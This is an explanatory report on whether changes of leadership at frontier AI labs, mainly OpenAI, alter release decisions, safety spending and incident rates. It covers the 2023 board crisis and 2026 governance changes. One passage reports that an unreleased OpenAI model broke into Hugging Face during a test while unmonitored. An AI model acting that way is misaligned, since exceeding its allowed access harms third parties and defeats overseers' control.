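# Whether a change of leadership at a frontier AI lab changes its safety outcomes

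## How a new leader could affect safety, and why the effect is hard to see

A frontier AI lab is a company or division that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, the Google division that makes the Gemini models. A handful of people run each lab, and its leadership sometimes changes. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. Demis Hassabis handed over daily control of Google DeepMind in 2026.

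Leadership changes at frontier AI labs matter to outsiders partly because leaders decide how much testing a model gets before the public can use it. A new leader might decide differently, and more or fewer things might then go wrong. This effect is hard to detect because the labs are young, they have changed leaders only a few times, and outsiders see little of how they make decisions. Researchers have studied the same question for longer in hospitals, nuclear plants and heavy industry, where there are more leaders to compare and more accidents to count.

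### What changes, and what might change with it

Leadership turnover here means the replacement of a chief executive, the head of an AI division, or board members. It excludes the departure of safety managers, which can attract just as much attention, because a head of safety who resigns in protest has usually lost an argument with a leader who remains in charge.

A departure is forced when the board dismisses the leader, and voluntary when the leader chooses to leave. Press releases are a poor guide to which happened, because a leader who expects to be dismissed has a strong reason to resign first.

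Successors also differ in whether they come from inside the lab. An insider knows its tests and people, and probably helped form its present habits. An outsider has to learn how the lab works, but has less reason to defend those habits. *Managerial succession and firm performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2004) found that companies' accounting results improved more after a change of chief executive when the successor came from outside. But the study measured financial performance, and an outsider who is good for profits could be good or bad for safety.

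A chief executive makes decisions every day, while a board acts rarely, mostly by hiring and firing the chief executive and by blocking or reversing particular decisions. A new board may therefore have no visible effect for a year and then suddenly change how the lab is run. If the chief executive and the board change in the same month, observers can't separate their effects afterwards.

Safety outcomes here means release decisions, safety spending and the incident rate. A release decision covers whether a lab makes a model available, when, to whom and after how much testing. Those users include the lab's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, for example, deals separately with models in research, models in internal use and models on public release. Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that a lab gives to safety work. The incident rate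 is the number of harmful or dangerous events in a period, relative to how much people use the product. If use doubles while incidents rise by half, the rate falls by a quarter.

A lab's recorded incident rate can go up while its models become safer. If the lab spends more on monitoring, it will catch events that it used to miss.

### Who can approve or stop a release

OpenAI is the most explicit of the three labs about who makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to deploy a model and accepts any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but the leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can delay a release, according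 to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so these details may change.

Google spreads release decisions over committees. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases, while a council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors advises on longer-term risks. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches one of the framework's risk thresholds can be released only after an "appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not name that function in the framework's chapter on governance, so it is hard to tell how much the head of Google DeepMind can decide alone.

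The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force until February 2026 provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made deployment decisions jointly with the chief executive. It also committed the company to a process for staff to report suspected breaches to that officer anonymously. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports (Anthropic, 2026).

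A new chief executive of OpenAI would immediately hold formal power over releases, but at Google DeepMind, a new head's power would depend on who sits in an existing forum and how often they disagree with the new head.

### The routes from a leader to an outcome

Approving a release is only the most direct thing a leader does. Most of the influence runs through duller channels.

A new leader could affect safety by changing the resources it gets. OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive, or the designated person, responsible for resourcing the safety work it calls for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing power they need. Every team in a lab wants more computing power, so even a chief executive who believed in the monitoring would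 have to defend it against colleagues with products to ship. One who doubted its value could find many other uses for the computing power.

A new leader could also affect safety through appointments. OpenAI's leadership picks the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, and members serve for one year. A new leader could therefore replace the whole group within about a year by letting terms run out, without breaking a rule or announcing a change of policy. Different people would then interpret the results of the same tests, and they would have considerable discretion because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" where the tests are inconclusive.

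A leader also sets the launch date. The advisory group can ask for further evaluation of a model's safeguards or deeper research into its capabilities. These requests take time, and the leader decides whether to delay the launch for them. Much of the pressure will come earlier, when the staff who plan the tests know the launch date and choose tests they can finish before it.

Changing who a safety team reports to may affect safety, even if no jobs or safeguards are cut. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that in August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. The move raised fears that the team would lose access to the models and some of its independence, and would be slower to detect threats.

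The last way a new leader could affect safety is through what staff believe the leader will reward. If one engineer delays a launch over an ambiguous test result, and another who approves a launch despite a similar result gets the promotion, staff will learn that caution can hurt their careers, even though no written policy includes this. Formal channels for raising concerns, which OpenAI and Anthropic both have, do little if people think using them will end their careers. This effect may well be the strongest, and it leaves the least public evidence. Outsiders mostly learn of it from people who have quit, who are not a random sample of the staff.

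A new leader can postpone a launch immediately but needs years to change who gets hired and what those people take for granted. A model that a lab releases two months after a new leader arrives was largely developed under the predecessor, with the predecessor's staff and budget, but its failures will occur in the new leader's first year.

### Four views of how much the leader matters

The argument that leaders affect outcomes goes back to *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984), which argued that an organisation's strategic choices and performance are "partially predicted by managerial background characteristics". Executives face more information than anyone can weigh, and they interpret it, as *Upper Echelons Theory* puts it, "through their own highly personalized lenses", formed by experience, values and personality. On this view, a former product manager and a former safety researcher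 will see different problems in the same worrying test result and choose different remedies. If the theory is right, outcomes should shift after a change of leader, in a direction that the new leader's background helps to predict.

An opposing view is that leaders mostly do what their situation demands. Its central concept is managerial discretion, the freedom a leader has to act given rivals, owners, regulators and staff. Hambrick himself developed the concept with Sydney Finkelstein in 1987 to explain when leaders matter. Discretion depends on the industry, the organisation and the manager, and where it is small, replacing the manager should change little.

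Competition limits a leader's discretion at an AI lab, and OpenAI and Google have written it into their own rules. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it judges how much risk its own release would add. A cautious leader and a reckless one would face the same rules and competitors, but they could differ in how readily they used the flexibility these rules allow.

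The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a different reason for doubting that the leader matters much. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people manage them, because their parts interact in ways no one foresaw and failures spread faster than operators can step in. If he is right, changing the leader of an organisation that runs such a technology does little to the accident rate, though leaders still have the large choice of whether to build the system at all.

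One recent incident fits both Perrow's view and that of Hambrick and Mason, so it cannot show which is right. In 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A follower of Perrow would call this a normal surprise in a complex system. A follower of Hambrick and Mason would answer that somebody decided which models to monitor, and that a more worried person might have monitored them all.

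A third group trusts boards and binding rules, because legal duties stay in place when the chief executive leaves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI commits to withholding any model whose remaining risk is too high and to publishing material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. A new chief executive could still weaken the framework but would have to do it in public. For deployment decisions, however, the document refers to the *Preparedness Framework*, which gives the chief executive the final decision, so the rules that limit the chief executive also depend on that person's judgment of how much risk is too much.

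Evidence from ordinary companies gives this third view some support. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Firing a CEO Pay Off?* (2018) describes research on companies that made acquisitions. Their investment results improved after they dismissed a chief executive, and improved more where the board was more independent and where hedge funds, which tend to watch managers closely, owned more of the shares. One explanation is that good boards choose better successors, which would mean that the leader does affect results and that the board matters because it chooses the leader. Ponomareva et al. (2019) argue that directors who tightly restrict a manager prevent some good decisions as well as self-serving ones. At an AI lab, such a board could block a hasty release, but it could also block a safety measure it does not understand.

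The fourth view is that turnover itself does harm, whoever the new leader is. Decisions are delayed, the old chief's allies leave, and the new chief reorganises teams before learning what they do. People who hold this view usually cite work by Glenn Carroll in 1984 and Heather Haveman in 1993, which found that changing the chief often caused upheaval and rash decisions that outweighed the gains. If this applies to safety, it should suffer in the first year even under an excellent successor. This view is hard to reconcile with the improvement that Huson and colleagues found in company accounts, unless that improvement has another cause, which it may well have.

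The views differ most clearly in an imaginary case where a lab replaces a cautious chief with a hasty one while its rivals and the law stay the same. In real changes of leadership, other things always change too. In the imaginary case, Hambrick and Mason would expect less testing, while people who think leaders have little discretion would expect about the same amount. Those who emphasize boards and rules would ask whether anyone can still say no to the new chief. Those who blame turnover itself would expect a period of disruption, and would expect the same disruption if the cautious chief had replaced the hasty one.

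### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Comparing the years before and after a change of leader gives a biased estimate of the new leader's effect, because leaders often leave after an unusually bad period. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* estimates that between 38% and 55% of CEO departures, counting forced and voluntary ones together, would not have happened if performance had been good. Even the departures that a standard classification treats as voluntary become more common as results worsen, from 6.8% of chief executives a year at the best-performing companies to 13.7% at the worst.

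After an extreme result, such as an unusually bad stretch, the next result is likely to be closer to average, even if nothing has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Take a firm that has on average 4 serious incidents a year. The incidents are independent of one another and the underlying danger never changes, so the yearly counts follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Some years bring 2 incidents and some bring 6, purely by luck. The board dismisses the chief executive only after a year with 7 or more. Such years come up about 11% of the time, or once in nine years. How bad is the average year that ends in a dismissal? For a Poisson count X with a mean of 4, the answer is

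4 × P(X ≥ 6) / P(X ≥ 7) = 4 × 0.215 / 0.111 ≈ 7.8.

The following year is an ordinary one and averages 4 incidents. That is a fall of about half under the new chief, who has done nothing to cause it. The new chief will still get the credit, and the board will feel vindicated, even though the old chief was simply unlucky.

The more incidents a board tolerates in a year before it dismisses a leader, the more safety will appear to improve under the next one. If it waits for a year with 10 or more incidents, the year of the dismissal averages 10.5 incidents and the apparent improvement is 62%. The largest apparent improvements should therefore follow the worst years, even if leaders have no effect on safety.

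The example is extreme because it attributes everything to luck. At a real firm, the danger itself may have grown under the old chief, in which case a quiet year may not follow. Company accounts are hard to interpret for the same reason. Huson and colleagues found that results worsened before a change of chief executive and improved after it. That pattern alone doesn't show whether the new managers were better or the old ones were scapegoats for bad luck that was going to pass anyway.

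A new leader can also look worse than a predecessor who was lucky. In a University of Reading thesis, Yuan studied companies whose departing chief executives had been unusually successful. Their successors did worse in a simple comparison, partly because the luck did not last. After Yuan adjusted for cycles in growth, the successors did about as well as their predecessors. Similarly, a lab that changes its leader after a year with unusually few incidents should expect more the next year, so the increase would be weak evidence against the new leader.

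The standard remedy is a comparison group of similar organisations that kept their leader, which shows what would have happened anyway. In the example, these would be firms that also had 7 or more incidents but did not dismiss anyone. Their average also drops from 7.8 to 4, so the comparison shows no effect from the dismissal. If new leaders did cut the underlying rate from 4 to 3, the average would fall from 7.8 to 3 at firms with a new leader and to 4 at the others, and the true effect would be the difference of 1. About four fifths of the improvement at firms with a new leader would still be due to luck.

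Even a fair comparison needs a lot of data. A firm that still averages 4 incidents a year will have 3 or fewer in 43% of years, so one good year under a new leader is almost no evidence of improvement. Distinguishing a rate of 3 from a rate of 4 by the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would take about 55 years of records under each leader. Studies of hospitals and nuclear plants get around this problem by following many organisations at once and comparing each with itself over time.

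Researchers using a comparison group also have to account for everything else that changes in the same months. At AI labs, models become more capable, more people use them, and new laws come into force. The effects of these changes are easily mistaken for effects of leadership. OpenAI, for example, introduced new monitoring in the summer of 2026 without a change of chief executive. Constantin traced the rewriting of the company's safety rules to the break-in at Hugging Face and to the discovery that an upcoming model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. If a new chief executive had started that June, the monitoring would now look like a result of the change in leadership.

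Sometimes a decision to change safety policy leads to the change of leader, rather than the reverse. A board that has already decided to spend more on safety, or to release models faster, may look for a chief executive who will carry out the plan. The change then follows the appointment and matches the new leader's known opinions, as Hambrick and Mason would predict, even though the directors had made the decision beforehand.

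## OpenAI in 2023: the chief executive is removed, returns, and the board is replaced

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in November 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company. The board had six members. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman the president and Ilya Sutskever the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company and held no shares. Microsoft was the largest investor but had no seat. Any four directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors or employees.

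### Five days in November

On 16 November 2023, four board members (Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reconstructs these events using evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026.

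The public learned of Altman's removal on Friday 17 November. In the announcement by OpenAI (2023), the directors gave one reason, without an example: Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit that afternoon, TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported.

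On Saturday the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge, according to Sutskever's sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He opposed the proposal and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

Murati was trying to get Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, whom she called "rando twitch guy" in a text to Altman. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) reports that by Monday 20 November Altman and Brockman had agreed to join Microsoft. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed,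 three days after telling Altman on a video call that he was fired.

By Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman had a say in who joined. GeekWire describes a text thread, shown at the trial, in which he and three Microsoft executives discussed candidates. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, answered one name with a "strong, strong no". In March 2024 Altman returned to the board, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined it.

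OpenAI had the same chief executive in December as in October, but a mostly different board. Any effect of those five days on safety therefore came through the change of board, or through what everyone at the company had learned about the board's power.

### How far safety figured in the decision

The directors did not mention safety in their announcement, and they still put honesty first when they testified under oath. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the decision, according to Fortune (2026), and described a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo making the case against Altman, whom he accused of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI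 exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered the removal for at least a year and was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons, which gave him that majority. The timing did not depend on a run of accidents, so regression to the mean is a smaller concern here than in most before-and-after comparisons.

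Safety was part of the directors' case against Altman mainly because they thought he had misled people about it. The best-documented episode concerns the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft staff that reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go through the panel. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, and concluded that Altman's statement was untrue. Sutskever included the episode in his memo and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023.

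Questioning by OpenAI's lawyer showed that Sutskever's account rested entirely on Murati's. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence that Altman misreported legal advice about a safety review, but it does not establish that OpenAI skipped the review.

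Two older launches also counted against Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the board's red flags. Microsoft had tested a version of the model there in Bing before the Deployment Safety Board reviewed it. The other was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account fits Toner's complaint about oversight.

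The review panel was not especially rigorous, so a model could pass it after a fairly rough examination. Toner said the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial.

The final quarrel was about a paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023. It said that ChatGPT's release had added to competitive pressure in the industry, and contrasted the release with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. Altman objected. According to *China Entrepreneur* magazine (2026), summarising the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, he then told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should leave the board. Sutskever asked that director, who denied saying so and had not read the paper. A board that relies mostly on its chief executive for information about the company has a serious problem if it cannot trust what he says about its own members.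 Sutskever, too, thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate", and at one point he supported Toner's removal.

McCauley linked the distrust directly to safety. She testified that directors doubted whether they were really overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher", according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati, whose evidence had done much to persuade the board, testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

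Altman says the board misread him. He told the court in May 2026, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticised how the directors handled his removal, and Sutskever partly agrees with that criticism. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. The directors had not given Altman a chance to answer, and Sutskever knew of no attempt to interview the colleagues his memo named as witnesses.

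The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, an account of The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, WilmerHale wrote no report, so outsiders cannot see how it weighed the evidence.

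WilmerHale's finding and the former directors' testimony conflict less than they appear to. Toner and McCauley said they could not rely on Altman's word, including about safety reviews, but no director has said that a particular model was too dangerous to release. The jury in the 2026 trial found for OpenAI and Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but the verdict did not settle who was right because Musk's case was about the company's conversion to a for-profit business.

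By Murati's account, the removal failed because OpenAI would not have survived it. She testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and in June 2026 she said it would have "imploded" without her intervention, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. Sutskever also said he signed the letter to save the company. Even some safety staff preferred Altman's return. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI, testified that she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care less about safety.

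The threat to leave was real, but Murati helped create the danger she describes. She accepted the job of interim chief executive, did not tell her staff that her complaints had influenced the decision, and put her name first on the letter. Toner said that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had backed the decision in public, fewer people might have signed.

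### Release decisions

OpenAI published a beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 18 December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return. It contained the company's first written thresholds for holding back a dangerous model. Staff were to score each frontier model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if every score, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if every score was high or lower. As in the 2025 version, management would make these decisions and the board could reverse them.

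OpenAI had planned a policy of this kind before the crisis. On 26 October, three weeks before the dismissal, it announced the team that would write it. The crisis may have affected details such as the board's right to reverse a decision, but outsiders cannot tell because OpenAI has not published its earlier drafts.

GPT-4o was the first major release to test the framework. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July The Washington Post reported that the safety staff had compressed the new framework's tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that a later analysis had found the model more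 persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. But OpenAI's full assessment, published in August, scored GPT-4o's persuasiveness as just inside the medium band, and the framework permitted the release of medium-risk models. The remaining complaint is that OpenAI set the launch date first and shortened the tests to meet it.

OpenAI let competitors influence its launch dates long before November 2023. According to Hao's book, as *China Entrepreneur* summarises it, the safety team dropped its objections to releasing GPT-3 in June 2020 after hearing that Google was about to launch a similar model. In the autumn of 2022, managers heard that Anthropic might soon release a chatbot, and OpenAI put ChatGPT together in about two weeks. Both rumours were wrong. Altman was chief executive and the old board was in place both times.

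The best evidence that something changed is GPT-4, which OpenAI said it had spent six months making safer before releasing it in March 2023. Those six months are not directly comparable to the one week, because they covered all the work of making GPT-4 safer, including training it to refuse dangerous requests, while the week covered one set of tests on a later model that was a smaller advance. Those tests did not exist when GPT-4 came out.

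OpenAI also held some products back in 2024. In March it showed a system that could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but declined to release it widely because of the risk of misuse. In June it postponed GPT-4o's new voice mode by a month, partly to improve how the model refused certain content. But Fortune reported on 1 October that staff had complained that o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was released prematurely. The record for the year is mixed, and no launch was as abrupt as ChatGPT's.

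### The computing power promised to Superalignment

The evidence on safety spending is more damaging to OpenAI. On 5 July 2023 the company created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

The wording of this promise, which most people remember as "20% of computing power for safety", can be read in very different ways. It could mean a fifth of the July 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or a fixed total equal to a fifth of one year's capacity at the 2023 level, spread evenly over the four years. Under the second reading, the team would get 5% of the 2023 capacity each year. If OpenAI's capacity doubled annually, the team's share of the total would be 5% in the first year, 2.5% in the second, and about 0.6% in the fourth.

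Fortune (2024) reported that the team's budget never came near the pledged 20%. A source told the magazine that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. After resigning in May 2024, Leike also said publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month, ten months into the four-year period, and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

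Five people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that its problems in getting computing power worsened after the November confrontation between Altman and the board. This is the most direct evidence that the failed removal affected safety at OpenAI, but it also implies that the problems began before the confrontation.

An email that Scott, the Microsoft executive, sent to colleagues on 19 November 2023 supports the earlier start. In it he explained why he thought the board had fired Altman. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reprints the opening, in which Scott described Sutskever as "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam, over a variety of issues". *Why Sam Altman was fired* explains that one of these issues was how to divide graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. ChatGPT needed more and more of them, and researchers felt that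 the products were leaving them with too few. Scott was reporting at second hand and worked for the investor that profited from the products. His account also concerns research in general, and Superalignment was only one of the groups that wanted chips. Still, he wrote within two days of the dismissal, before anyone could blame the shortage on how the crisis ended.

OpenAI was also short of computing capacity that month. On 14 November, three days before the board announced the dismissal, Altman paused new subscriptions to ChatGPT's paid version because demand exceeded what the company's computers could handle. Any team without a product to sell would probably have had more trouble getting chips that winter, regardless of who sat on the board.

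Unlike other research teams, Superalignment lost a powerful advocate in November. Sutskever, one of its two leaders, was a founder, a director and the chief scientist. After the failed attempt to remove Altman, he had no board seat and, by press accounts, did not return to regular work before he resigned. Leike then had to argue for chips against managers with customers waiting, without his most influential colleague. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published its allocations. It would explain why the team's members noticed a change in November even though demand for ChatGPT had been rising all year.

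### Who left, and why

OpenAI published no count of incidents for 2023 or 2024, so outsiders cannot compare its incident rate before and after the board changed. Departures are easier to track but are a much weaker guide to safety, because people leave for many reasons and a team can lose members without doing worse work.

Leike gave the clearest reason for leaving. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote on 17 May 2024, two days after his resignation became public. He also wrote that he had for quite some time disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities, which again puts the start of the trouble before the end of 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. In August he estimated that the company had lost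 nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of advanced AI.

Others gave different reasons for leaving. Sutskever resigned in the same week as Leike, and said under oath that he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on safety research. He wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI, and praised its leaders' commitment to that research. Murati resigned on 25 September. Fortune (2024) mentions lingering resentment over her role in the removal, though her spokesperson disputed that management struggles contributed to her decision. Miles Brundage, who led the team advising OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left in October because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and OpenAI dissolved that team too.

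People who stay on good terms with a former employer may keep their shares, their friends and their chance of going back, while those who leave angry want the public to know why. Schulman may therefore have softened his account out of politeness, and Kokotajlo may have overcounted the departures. Both agree that many of the people most worried about advanced AI had left by the end of 2024.

Such people had left OpenAI before. At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, the vice-president for research, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. They had objected to the pace of commercial releases, and several of them had raised doubts about Altman with the board. According to *China Entrepreneur*, about a third of the team that had scaled up GPT-3 went with them. Those departures came three years before the failed removal and closely resemble the ones in 2024, so the events of November 2023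 cannot fully explain the later departures.

### A weaker board or a bigger business

One explanation for all this is that the failed removal weakened the board's check on the chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats, and he took part in discussions about their replacements. By the autumn of 2024 the executives most closely involved had also left, which investors would welcome, according to Fortune (2024). Any later director who considered dismissing Altman would have to expect the staff to threaten to leave again. If the board cannot use its power to dismiss him, that power gives it little influence over launch dates.

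But the old board had not been much of a check either. It had not approved the launch of ChatGPT, and it depended on Altman for most of what it knew. Its one strong power was to dismiss him, and when it did, the staff and Microsoft were able to get the decision reversed. They could probably have done the same a few months earlier, so the events of November revealed the board's weakness more than they caused it. The new directors also kept the formal right to dismiss Altman, gained the written right to reverse a release, and set up a safety and security committee in May 2024.

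The other explanation is that OpenAI's growth would have led to the same changes even if the board had never tried to remove Altman. ChatGPT was using up the chips, OpenAI was timing its launches around its rivals, and in September 2024 it was planning to lift the cap on its investors' profits and give Altman shares for the first time. Growth explains the hurried launches well, since they began in 2020, and also the shortage of computing power, which people at OpenAI and Microsoft were complaining about before the dismissal. It is a weaker explanation for the deterioration in Superalignment's position that five sources describe after the dismissal.

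The two explanations also overlap, because OpenAI's growth helped to defeat the board. When the directors dismissed Altman, employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Microsoft was also rich enough to offer every employee a job. In 2019, before ChatGPT and when employees had few shares worth selling, a dismissed chief executive would have found it much harder to rally the staff.

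OpenAI's growth explains how it released its models in 2024 better than the change of leadership does. The failed attempt to remove Altman probably worsened Superalignment's existing shortage of chips, more likely because the team lost Sutskever than because of anything the new directors decided. OpenAI could test this by publishing how many chips each research team received before and after November 2023. If teams that had no part in the dispute lost as much as Superalignment did, the cause was demand for ChatGPT.

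## OpenAI in 2026: new directors and departing safety managers under the same chief executive

Sam Altman remained OpenAI's chief executive in 2026, three years after an earlier board had tried to dismiss him. Several safety managers left that year, and a researcher who thinks the whole industry is running unacceptable risks joined the board. OpenAI also twice stopped training its strongest models. A change of chief executive cannot have caused any of this, so the year shows how much a lab's safety decisions can shift without one.

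### The committee that can delay a release

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Jan Leike publicly complained that the company was putting products ahead of safety. The board named Bret Taylor as chair and Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman as members (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat, so he was helping to supervise his own decisions.

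Altman left the committee in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, became its chair. OpenAI gave the committee, along with the full board, the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. Managers brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, so it still learns about the models mostly from the people whose work it is checking, much as the old board depended on Altman.

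The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for a year, and they made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed the change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreements require safety decisions to come before financial ones. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board, not the company's, but he may attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. According to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, the California agreement names only Kolter and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

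Kolter said the agreements confirmed that his committee can delay or block a model's release until safeguards are in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, and there is no public record that it has.

Accounts of the committee's power also vary. Kolter told the Associated Press that "we can request delays", which sounds like a request managers could dispute. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) says the committee has final authority over releases. That goes further than the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, in which OpenAI lets its leadership approve or reject proposed safeguards while the committee "provides oversight". A committee with a veto can also influence releases without using it, because managers may hold back a model they expect it to block. Such influence would leave no public trace, so the lack of a known veto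 is only weak evidence that the committee has little effect.

### Safety managers leave

The first prominent departure of 2026 came in early January, when OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president in charge of product policy who had opposed plans for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT. According to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". In February OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a successor to Superalignment, after 16 months. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in early July.

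Four days after Achiam's resignation, Gizmodo reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving too. As head of safety systems, he had overseen the tests for dangerous capabilities since 2024. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. She became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese.

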